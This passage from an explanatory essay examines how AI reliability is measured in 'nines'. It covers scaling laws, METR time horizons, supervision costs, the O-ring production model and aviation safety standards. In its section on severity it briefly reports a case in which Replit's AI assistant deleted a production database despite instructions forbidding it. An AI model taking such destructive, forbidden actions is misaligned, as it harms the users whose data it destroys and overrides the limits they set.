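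Cost figures are even harder to find. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and Kelly's $25 billion is a single total that isn't broken down by nine. Some of the cars' reliability also comes from people. Karpathy suspects that remote staff help the cars more often than passengers realise, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. The safety records show that driverless cars can be considerably safer than human drivers in the places where Waymo operates, but they aren't evidence for or against the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work.

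For deaths, there is too little data to show even the next nine. Kelly puts the human rate at about one death per 100 million miles. To show a rate ten times lower, a fleet would have to drive 3 billion miles, eleven times Waymo's total, without a fatal crash.

### From training compute to nines

Language models allow a more exact estimate, because researchers have measured how their performance changes with the amount of computation used in training, known as compute. Fogelson and colleagues use these measurements to work out how much compute each further nine takes. They start from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In it, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a model may improve smoothly on each token, and that the jump comes from a test that gives credit only if a whole series of tokens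 is right.

The derivation has four steps.

1. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some of this loss is unavoidable because language is unpredictable. The avoidable part, L, falls as a power of training compute C, so L = A × C^(−α), where A and α are constants.
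2. If L is roughly −ln(p) for a typical token, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−L).
3. An answer of T tokens, treated as independent, is right with probability e^(−LT). This is the compounding rule again.
4. When errors are rare, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate is about LT. It is proportional to the loss and also falls as C^(−α).

Taking logarithms shows that the number of nines equals α × log10(C) minus a constant, so nines rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Halving the errors takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate this factor at roughly 90 for the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which corresponds to an α of about 0.154.

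Adding a full nine then takes 10^(1/α), or about three million, times the compute. Ten times the compute removes only 30 percent of the errors. These figures are very sensitive to α. If α were 0.2, halving the errors would take 32 times the compute and adding a nine would take 100,000 times. If α were 0.1, the factors would be about 1,000 and 10 billion.

The table follows a model that starts at 1 percent accuracy, with 90 times more compute in each row.

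| Training compute | Accuracy | Nines | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004 | |
| 90 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 8,100 | 32% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 730,000 | 56% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 66 million | 75% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5.9 billion | 87% | 0.87 | 0.27 |

The loss halves with each row, so each accuracy is the square root of the one before. Accuracy rises quickly in the middle of its range and slowly near 100%. The gain in nines starts far below 0.30 per row and approaches that figure, so nines follow a straight line only once errors are fairly rare.

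Multiplying compute by three million for each further nine is a much steeper requirement than either rule for driverless cars. It can still be consistent with Karpathy's claim if the effort is measured in time. When a developer's compute grows by the same percentage every year, multiplying it by three million takes as long for the fourth nine as for the second.

Horizon length also grows slowly with compute in this model. Setting e^(−LT) equal to the required success rate s gives T = −ln(s)/L, without assuming that errors are rare. The horizon is therefore proportional to C^0.154, so ten times the compute lengthens it by only 43 percent. Horizon length can rise exponentially over time only because compute and the other inputs do too. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute each year, the horizon would soon almost stop growing.

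### Checking the model against METR's time horizon

The model predicts much slower progress than METR has measured. If compute grows fivefold a year, the 90-fold increase needed to halve the errors takes 2.8 years. Halving the errors doubles the horizon, so the horizon should double every 2.8 years. METR originally estimated that its time horizon doubled every seven months. Ho and colleagues' formula implies even faster growth of 7.6-fold a year, or a doubling about every four months.

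Fivefold growth in raw compute doesn't account for better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same compute. The appendix to Fogelson and colleagues' paper gives growth rates of 4.1-fold a year for leading developers' training compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 11.5-fold a year in what the paper calls effective compute.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to halve errors | Time per nine |
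|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4.1-fold | 3.2 years | 10.6 years |
| Compute | 5-fold | 2.8 years | 9.3 years |
| Compute and algorithms | 11.5-fold | 1.8 years | 6.1 years |
| METR's horizon, doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 1.9 years |

The last row assumes that a horizon doubles when errors halve. Even with algorithmic progress included, the predicted doubling time is about three times METR's. To match METR's, α would have to be about 0.49 rather than 0.154. Halving errors would then take about 4 times the effective compute, rather than 90 times.

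Better algorithms alone can't plausibly explain the difference if they act only as a fixed multiplier on compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 550-fold a year to produce a seven-month doubling. But some improvements may raise α itself, and Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gundlach and others in which much of the measured progress was of this kind. Raising α from 0.154 to 0.2 cuts the compute needed to halve the errors by almost two thirds.

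Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, is a more likely explanation for much of the difference. It can reduce errors on tasks without much effect on how well the model predicts ordinary text, which is what the Chinchilla law describes.

The best measurements of how reinforcement learning scales come from board games such as Hex and Connect Four, where a player's Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise as a power of compute, just as successes per error do in the model above. These results support the model's power-law form but don't provide a value of α for AI agents.

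Models can also use more compute when they answer, for example by reasoning longer or making several attempts. If every problem in a set has a 50 percent chance of success per attempt and a checker recognises right answers, failures halve with each attempt. Each nine then takes 3.3 more attempts, which fits Karpathy's rule exactly. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. According to a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and others, cited by Fogelson and colleagues, this mix can explain why failures often fall only as a power of the number of attempts. Each nine then again multiplies the compute needed. Fogelson and colleagues also cite Ord's finding that METR's time horizon shows sharply diminishing returns to compute at run time. Voting can add nines with much less compute, but only for short steps with answers that are easy to compare.

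The derivation itself may also fail for long tasks. It treats any difficulty in predicting a token as a chance of error, but a model can choose different words from the original author and still be right. Most tokens have little effect on the result, so a model could become much better at the important ones while its average loss barely fell. The derivation also does not account for an agent's ability to notice and fix its mistakes.

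Another weak point is the conversion from steps to human working time. If a task that takes a person four times as long has only twice as many steps at which an agent could fail, halving the error rate quadruples the time horizon. This would double the effective α to 0.31, still below 0.49.

The evidence supports the shape of the relationship better than its slope. Fogelson and colleagues cite two studies in which benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. A third study they cite found a power law between METR's time horizon and training compute, although it partly relied on estimated horizons. Because the slope is less certain, it would be a mistake to assume that halving an agent's errors takes 90 times as much compute. The prediction that horizons would grow more slowly if inputs did holds for any fixed value of α, so it doesn't depend on that figure.

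### Rich and poor developers

Fogelson and colleagues found that poorer developers catch up on measures with an upper limit. They compared a leading developer that triples its training spending every year with one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. At the paper's growth rates, the poorer developer follows the same path at about 55 percent of the leader's speed.

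They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two such developers eventually falls to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, and a measure without one is usually mighty. Under a technical condition on how steadily the measure grows, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). Nines grow faster than that, as log C, so in this model the gap widens by the same number of nines every year.

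The table gives figures for the paper's two software engineers, one who wants accuracy over a few hours' work and one who wants the longest possible task. It uses the constants from the paper's appendix, including a seven-month doubling time, and assumes both developers started level when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Each cell gives the richer developer's figure first.

| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks | Nines on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
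|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% and 42% | 0.6 and 0.2 | 3.5 hours and 42 minutes |
| 7 | 99.4% and 87% | 2.2 and 0.9 | 400 hours and 10 hours |
| 12 | 99.997% and 99.2% | 4.5 and 2.1 | 154,000 hours and 250 hours |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The first engineer sees the gap shrink from 32 percentage points to less than one, while the second sees the richer developer's lead grow from a factor of 5 to about 600. But if the first engineer counted the remaining mistakes, the poorer developer's model would have about 250 times as many as the richer developer's by year 12. So a measure with an upper limit can become mighty without any change in the task, if its users start to count how far results fall short of the limit.

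The gap can also stop mattering, as in chess. Programs that run on more powerful computers still beat weaker programs, but a cheap phone can now defeat the world champion, so a better engine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans. Similarly, restricting a rival's access to chips may only delay a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, but it could preserve a lead for much longer if the size of the lead is what matters.

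The gap on a measure with an upper limit usually widens before it closes. In this illustration, the gap on one-hour tasks peaks about three and a half years after the two developers start level. The result is also about the distant future, and it assumes that spending keeps growing exponentially and that useful ideas spread. If investors stopped paying for ever-larger models, the richer developer would lose its faster growth, and the gap in nines would stop widening. If a leading company kept its best algorithms secret, poorer developers would take longer to catch up, even on meek measures.

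### Recalcitrance and the unit of capability

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word recalcitrance for a system's resistance to efforts to make it more intelligent. In his formula, intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, weighted by skill, divided by recalcitrance. In forecasts where AI systems help to improve their successors, the added effort speeds up progress if recalcitrance stays constant or falls. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, progress can slow down despite the extra effort.

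But recalcitrance is effort per unit of intelligence, so its trend depends on the unit. Suppose Karpathy is right and each nine takes one unit of work. The table shows the work needed to gain one percentage point of accuracy, one nine, or 100 steps of 50% horizon under the compounding rule.

| Stage | Work per percentage point | Work per nine | Work per 100 steps of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 0.11 | 1 | 1.6 |
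| 99% to 99.9% | 1.1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 11 | 1 | 0.016 |

At each stage, recalcitrance rises tenfold if progress is measured in percentage points, stays constant if it is measured in nines, and falls tenfold if it is measured in horizon length. Two people could therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether AI is getting harder or easier to improve.

Recalcitrance also depends on the unit of effort. If effort is training compute and α is 0.154, recalcitrance rises on all three measures. Each nine takes three million times as much compute as the previous one but adds only ten times as many steps, so the compute per added step also rises steeply. If effort is years of work at a developer whose compute grows exponentially, the same model gives the pattern in the table.

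METR's data are consistent with either rising or falling recalcitrance, even when the unit of capability is fixed. With a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than training compute at 4.1-fold, so each extra hour of horizon takes more compute than the last. At the 7.6-fold growth implied by Ho and colleagues' formula, each extra hour takes less. But if better algorithms count as effort, each extra hour takes more effort than the last even at 7.6-fold growth, because effective compute grows about 11.5-fold a year. A forecast that relies on falling recalcitrance therefore has to specify how it measures capability and whether it treats better algorithms as part of the effort or a result of it.

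## Choosing a scale by what a failure costs

Whether the next nine is worth its cost to a developer depends on what failures cost the people who use the system. In the simplest case, every failure costs the same, and plain accuracy is the better measure. If each failure costs $20 to put right, going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy over 1,000 tasks prevents 90 failures and saves $1,800. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent prevents 9 failures and saves $180, a tenth as much, although both gains cut the error rate tenfold.

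On this reasoning, a percentage point is worth the same anywhere on the scale because it always prevents the same number of failures. If each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, each one returns a tenth as much as the one before, unless people also give the system ten times as many tasks. But the argument holds only if people use the system for the same tasks at every level of accuracy and every failure does the same amount of harm. If either condition fails, a late gain can be worth more than an early one.

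### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a success brings a benefit B and a failure causes a loss L, both compared with not using the system. At accuracy p, the average result per task is pB − (1 − p)L. On average, using the system is better than not using it when p is greater than L/(B + L), the break-even accuracy.

If each success is worth $10 and each failure wastes $5 of somebody's time, the break-even accuracy is 5/15, or 33 percent. If each failure instead sends money to the wrong account and costs $990, the break-even accuracy is 990/1,000, or 99 percent. The table shows what 1,000 tasks are worth in each case to someone who doesn't use the system when it would lose money.

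| Accuracy | Value if a failure costs $5 | Value if a failure costs $990 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,500 | $0 (not used) |
| 90% | $8,500 | $0 (not used) |
| 99% | $9,850 | $0 (break-even) |
| 99.9% | $9,985 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $9,999 | $9,900 |

When failures are cheap, a system provides most of its value before it reaches the first nine (90% accuracy). When failures are costly, the first two nines are worth nothing, and the third, from 99% to 99.9%, is worth $9,000. Beyond the third nine, the case for plain accuracy applies again, because the fourth nine adds only $900.

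The system breaks even when its odds of success (successes per failure) equal L/B. If failures become ten times as costly, the system needs ten times the odds, which is about one more nine when L is already much larger than B. If about as many jobs have L/B between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and so on, each further nine makes the system worth using for about the same number of new jobs. That would give some support to counting nines across a whole economy, even though no single user values each nine equally. But jobs with costly failures may be rarer.

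The alternative to an AI agent is often a person who also makes mistakes. Suppose a success is worth $100, a failure costs $900, and a person charges $30 per task and succeeds 98 percent of the time. An agent charges $1. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10 per task, so the agent's $29 saving offsets a shortfall of 2.9 points, and the agent is the better choice above 95.1 percent accuracy. In this case, the difference in accuracy can be compared directly with the saving, unlike the difference in nines (1.7 against 1.3).

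### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose an agent's failures are obvious at once. If the agent runs for T minutes between failures and a person needs s minutes to sort out each one, the agent needs the person for s minutes out of every T + s. One person can therefore supervise at most (T + s)/s such agents.

| Accuracy | Running time between failures | Agents per person | Supervision per task |
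|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 minutes | 11 | 1 minute |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes | 101 | 6 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10,000 minutes | 1,001 | 0.6 seconds |

The real numbers would be lower, since several agents will sometimes fail at once and have to wait. Even so, each added nine lets one person oversee about ten times as many agents, with no upper limit. But the money saved per task shrinks with each nine. If the supervisor costs $1 a minute, supervision costs $1 per task at 90 percent accuracy, 10 cents at 99 percent and 1 cent at 99.9 percent, so the second nine saves 90 cents per task and the third saves 9 cents.

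Higher accuracy helps much less if somebody has to check every result to find the failures. If a check takes 2 minutes and the agent waits during it, one person can handle 4.3 agents at 90 percent accuracy, 5.8 at 99 percent and 6.0 at 99.9 percent. Further nines hardly help, because checking a correct result takes as long as checking a wrong one.

### When a check becomes unnecessary

A system that is accurate enough may not need checking. Suppose a check costs $2 and finds every failure, repairing a failure it finds costs $10, and an undetected failure costs $500.

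| Accuracy | Cost per task with a check | Cost per task without one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.00 | $50.00 |
| 99% | $2.10 | $5.00 |
| 99.9% | $2.01 | $0.50 |
| 99.99% | $2.00 | $0.05 |

Someone who always picks the cheaper option saves 90 cents per task when accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, and $1.60 when it rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. The two options cost the same at about 99.6 percent accuracy. Below that point, each additional tenth of a percentage point saves 1 cent per task, while above it the same gain saves 50 cents.

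If a user stops checking exactly at the break-even point, the cost starts to fall faster but doesn't jump. A more cautious user keeps checking until there is good evidence of 99.9 percent accuracy, and the cost then drops at once from $2.01 to 50 cents. The caution is reasonable, since by the rule of three, it takes about 735 trials without a failure just to show that the system has reached the break-even point.

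*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around this effect, in which a firm's work is a series of steps, each done by a person or by AI. A person who gives a step to AI writes the request, checks the result and tries again until it is right. If each attempt takes t minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes on average. The firm can also chain several AI steps and check only the final result. For n equally difficult steps, the chain takes an average of t/q^n minutes of human time, while checking each step separately takes nt/q. With ten steps, the chain is quicker once q exceeds 77 percent. At 99 percent, the chain takes 1.1t minutes and checking each step takes 10.1t.

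In one of their examples, a firm has an easy step and a hard one, which together take 14 units of time by hand. When AI succeeds at the easy step less than half the time, the firm doesn't use it. Between 50 and about 92 percent, AI does only the easy step, and human time falls from 14 units to 10.3. Above 92 percent, the firm has AI do both steps in a chain, and human time falls to 4 units as AI approaches perfection. At that switch, the time saved by a given small improvement in AI rises nearly 29-fold.

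Some of this suddenness comes from the choice of axis. While AI's success rate on the easy step rises from 92 to 100 percent, its success rate on the hard step rises from 42 to 100 percent. If progress is measured by the hard step, the average time saved per percentage point is only about a quarter higher after the switch than before it. The time saved per point still jumps 29-fold at the switch itself on either axis, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the switch by the same factor.

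Demirer and colleagues assume that the person's check never misses an error and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Because no mistake reaches a customer in their model, it shows how accuracy saves checking time but not what undetected failures cost. For evidence, they combine records of AI use with lists of the steps in various jobs. Steps done by AI occur next to each other more often than chance would explain, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Both findings fit the model, though they might also arise because one piece of software often covers several neighbouring steps.

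### When one bad component spoils the product

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, uses it to introduce a model of production in which a mistake in any of n tasks can ruin the result. Each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of making the product worthless or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is

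k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B,

where k is the amount of capital, a is a constant that determines how much capital matters, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. If all the workers are equally skilled, the product in brackets is q^n, which is the compounding rule applied to value.

Because the skills multiply, improving one is worth more when the others are already high. Suppose a product takes ten tasks and one worker improves from 90 to 99 percent. The product gains 3.5 percent of its full value if the other nine workers are at 90 percent, and 8.2 percent if they are at 99 percent. Kremer concludes that firms with highly skilled workers will bid the most for other highly skilled workers, and that small differences in skill can produce large differences in wages and output.

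Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. The second assumption often fails for AI, because voting lets several runs of a cheap model match a much better one when answers are easy to compare. The assumption is more realistic when they aren't.

In another version of the model, workers notice a spoiled item and stop working on it. Mistakes at later stages then waste more finished work, so the best workers end up at the last stages. The value of another nine also depends on how soon someone notices an error. The table gives the average number of steps of work per good result for a ten-step task.

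| What happens after an error | Steps at 90% per step | Steps at 99% per step | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices until the end, then start again | 28.7 | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Someone notices at once, then start again | 18.7 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Someone notices at once and repeats only that step | 11.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to jobs that AI partly automates. In the model, a job's output is the product of the quality of each of its tasks, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus effect. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can devote more care to strategy.

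The derivation in aleximas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* starts with n equally important tasks and h hours. Each task gets h/n hours and has quality a × h/n, where a is now the worker's productivity. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours, so its quality rises by a factor of n/(n − k). Output is the product of the tasks' qualities, so it rises if θ is more than ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k) times the worker's old quality. When a machine takes over one task in ten, this factor is 0.39, so output can rise even if the machine does its task less than half as well as the worker did.

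That result depends on quality growing in proportion to time without limit. If quality is a probability of success, it can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who gets each of ten tasks right 99 percent of the time completes the whole job 90.4 percent of the time. Even if handing one task to a machine gave the worker enough time to do the other nine perfectly, the machine would need to succeed more than 90.4 percent of the time to improve the result. The focus effect should therefore be strongest where people do poor work for lack of time and weak where they are already reliable.

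Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. Adoption can then jump even when the machines improve gradually, so a sudden increase in AI use is poor evidence of a similar increase in ability. aleximas adds that a firm gains most from automating the last task in a job, because it still needs the worker until then. A small improvement in accuracy can be worth a great deal at that point, as with the last human check. Employment also depends on whether customers buy more when prices fall, which accuracy measures don't capture.

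### Severity and safety standards

Accuracy and nines count a formatting slip and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Suppose one agent fails 10 times in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $1 per failure, and another fails once in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $100,000. The first agent has two nines and the second has three, but the second agent's single failure costs 10,000 times as much as the first agent's ten failures combined.

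One remedy is to multiply the frequency of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results. The Princeton safety score does roughly this, multiplying the chance of a broken rule by the average severity. But it sets severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. That difference is far too small when the worst violation is deleting a database, which is another reason to report the most serious failures separately.

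Aviation engineers set the permitted rate of a failure based on its consequences. For catastrophic failures, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a target of one per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives such a number by assuming that an aircraft's systems should together cause less than one accident per 10 million hours and that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident. Each kind of failure may then occur at most once per billion hours, which is nine nines of reliability per hour.

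By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from component failure rates and the amount of redundancy. The FAA's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, counts several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. By the same standard, two copies of one AI model that both approve a payment would count as one safeguard until someone showed that they make different mistakes. The FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, as aircraft came to rely on more safety-critical systems, and intended the numbers to supplement engineering judgement.

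Industrial safety engineers use four safety integrity levels, each ten times as strict as the one below. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* gives two sets of limits. At the top level, equipment that acts only when needed may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, and equipment that works continuously may fail once in 100 million to 1 billion hours. The top level therefore requires four to five nines per demand or eight to nine nines per hour. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, does not accept claims of fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours for equipment in continuous use.

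These industries do count nines, but separately for each level of harm and always per hour or per demand. Their practice broadly agrees with the break-even formula, in which a tenfold greater loss requires about one more nine. But the formula is not enough for disasters, because it assumes that the gains from many successes can make up for an occasional failure. A company that would not survive a single failure can't rely on a favorable average, and many people would reject the same trade when the failure is a death.

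### Cheap checks and unseen mistakes

A 50 percent success rate can be enough when results are cheap to check. Suppose each attempt costs $1, each check costs $2, and doing the job by hand costs $60. At 50 percent success, a correct result takes two attempts on average and costs $6. At 99 percent it costs $3.03. The system breaks even with manual work at 5 percent success, and improving it beyond 50 percent saves at most another $3 per correct result, so an evaluator who reported only nines would miss almost all of the useful progress.

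The check has to be very accurate if successes are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, about 1 percent of the accepted ones are wrong, but if only 1 percent are right, about half of the accepted ones are wrong. Computer-verified proofs avoid this problem, but it remains when a tired person checks a report by skimming it.

Other work has to be right even though nobody checks it. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it when it happens. If a nightly backup silently skips a folder, the owner may find out only months later, when the files are gone. A second attempt can't help, because nobody knows the first one failed. For such work, the user needs to compare the error rate with the break-even level, counting the damage done before anyone notices.

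AI research includes some work where errors are easy to catch and some where they aren't. A researcher who wants a training program to run faster can time every change an agent suggests and discard the ones that don't help, so the agent may be useful even if only one suggestion in twenty works. The same project also depends on decisions that nobody is likely to recheck, such as which results to exclude or whether test questions leaked into the training data. If a study involves 40 such decisions and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is 67 percent. A study with a wrong conclusion might look exactly like a sound one. An agent could therefore greatly speed up the search for faster code and still be too unreliable to run a study alone.

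The table gives a suitable scale for six purposes, along with the mistake that is easiest to make.

| Purpose | Suitable scale | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on one test | Accuracy, with its margin of error | Treating the gap between two scores as the size of a lead in ability |
| Supervised use | Total cost or human time per correct result | Leaving out the time spent checking results that were right |
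| Unattended use | Error rate, compared with the break-even level B/(B + L) | Leaving out failures that nobody has noticed yet |
| Long chains of steps | Horizon length at the success rate the job requires | Working out a 99% horizon from a 50% one |
| Rare disasters | Failures per hour or per task, counted separately for each level of harm | Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that can fail together |
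| Forecasting | Time taken to get from one fixed score to another, or a trend that appears on several scales | Mistaking the curvature of a scale for a change in the pace of progress |
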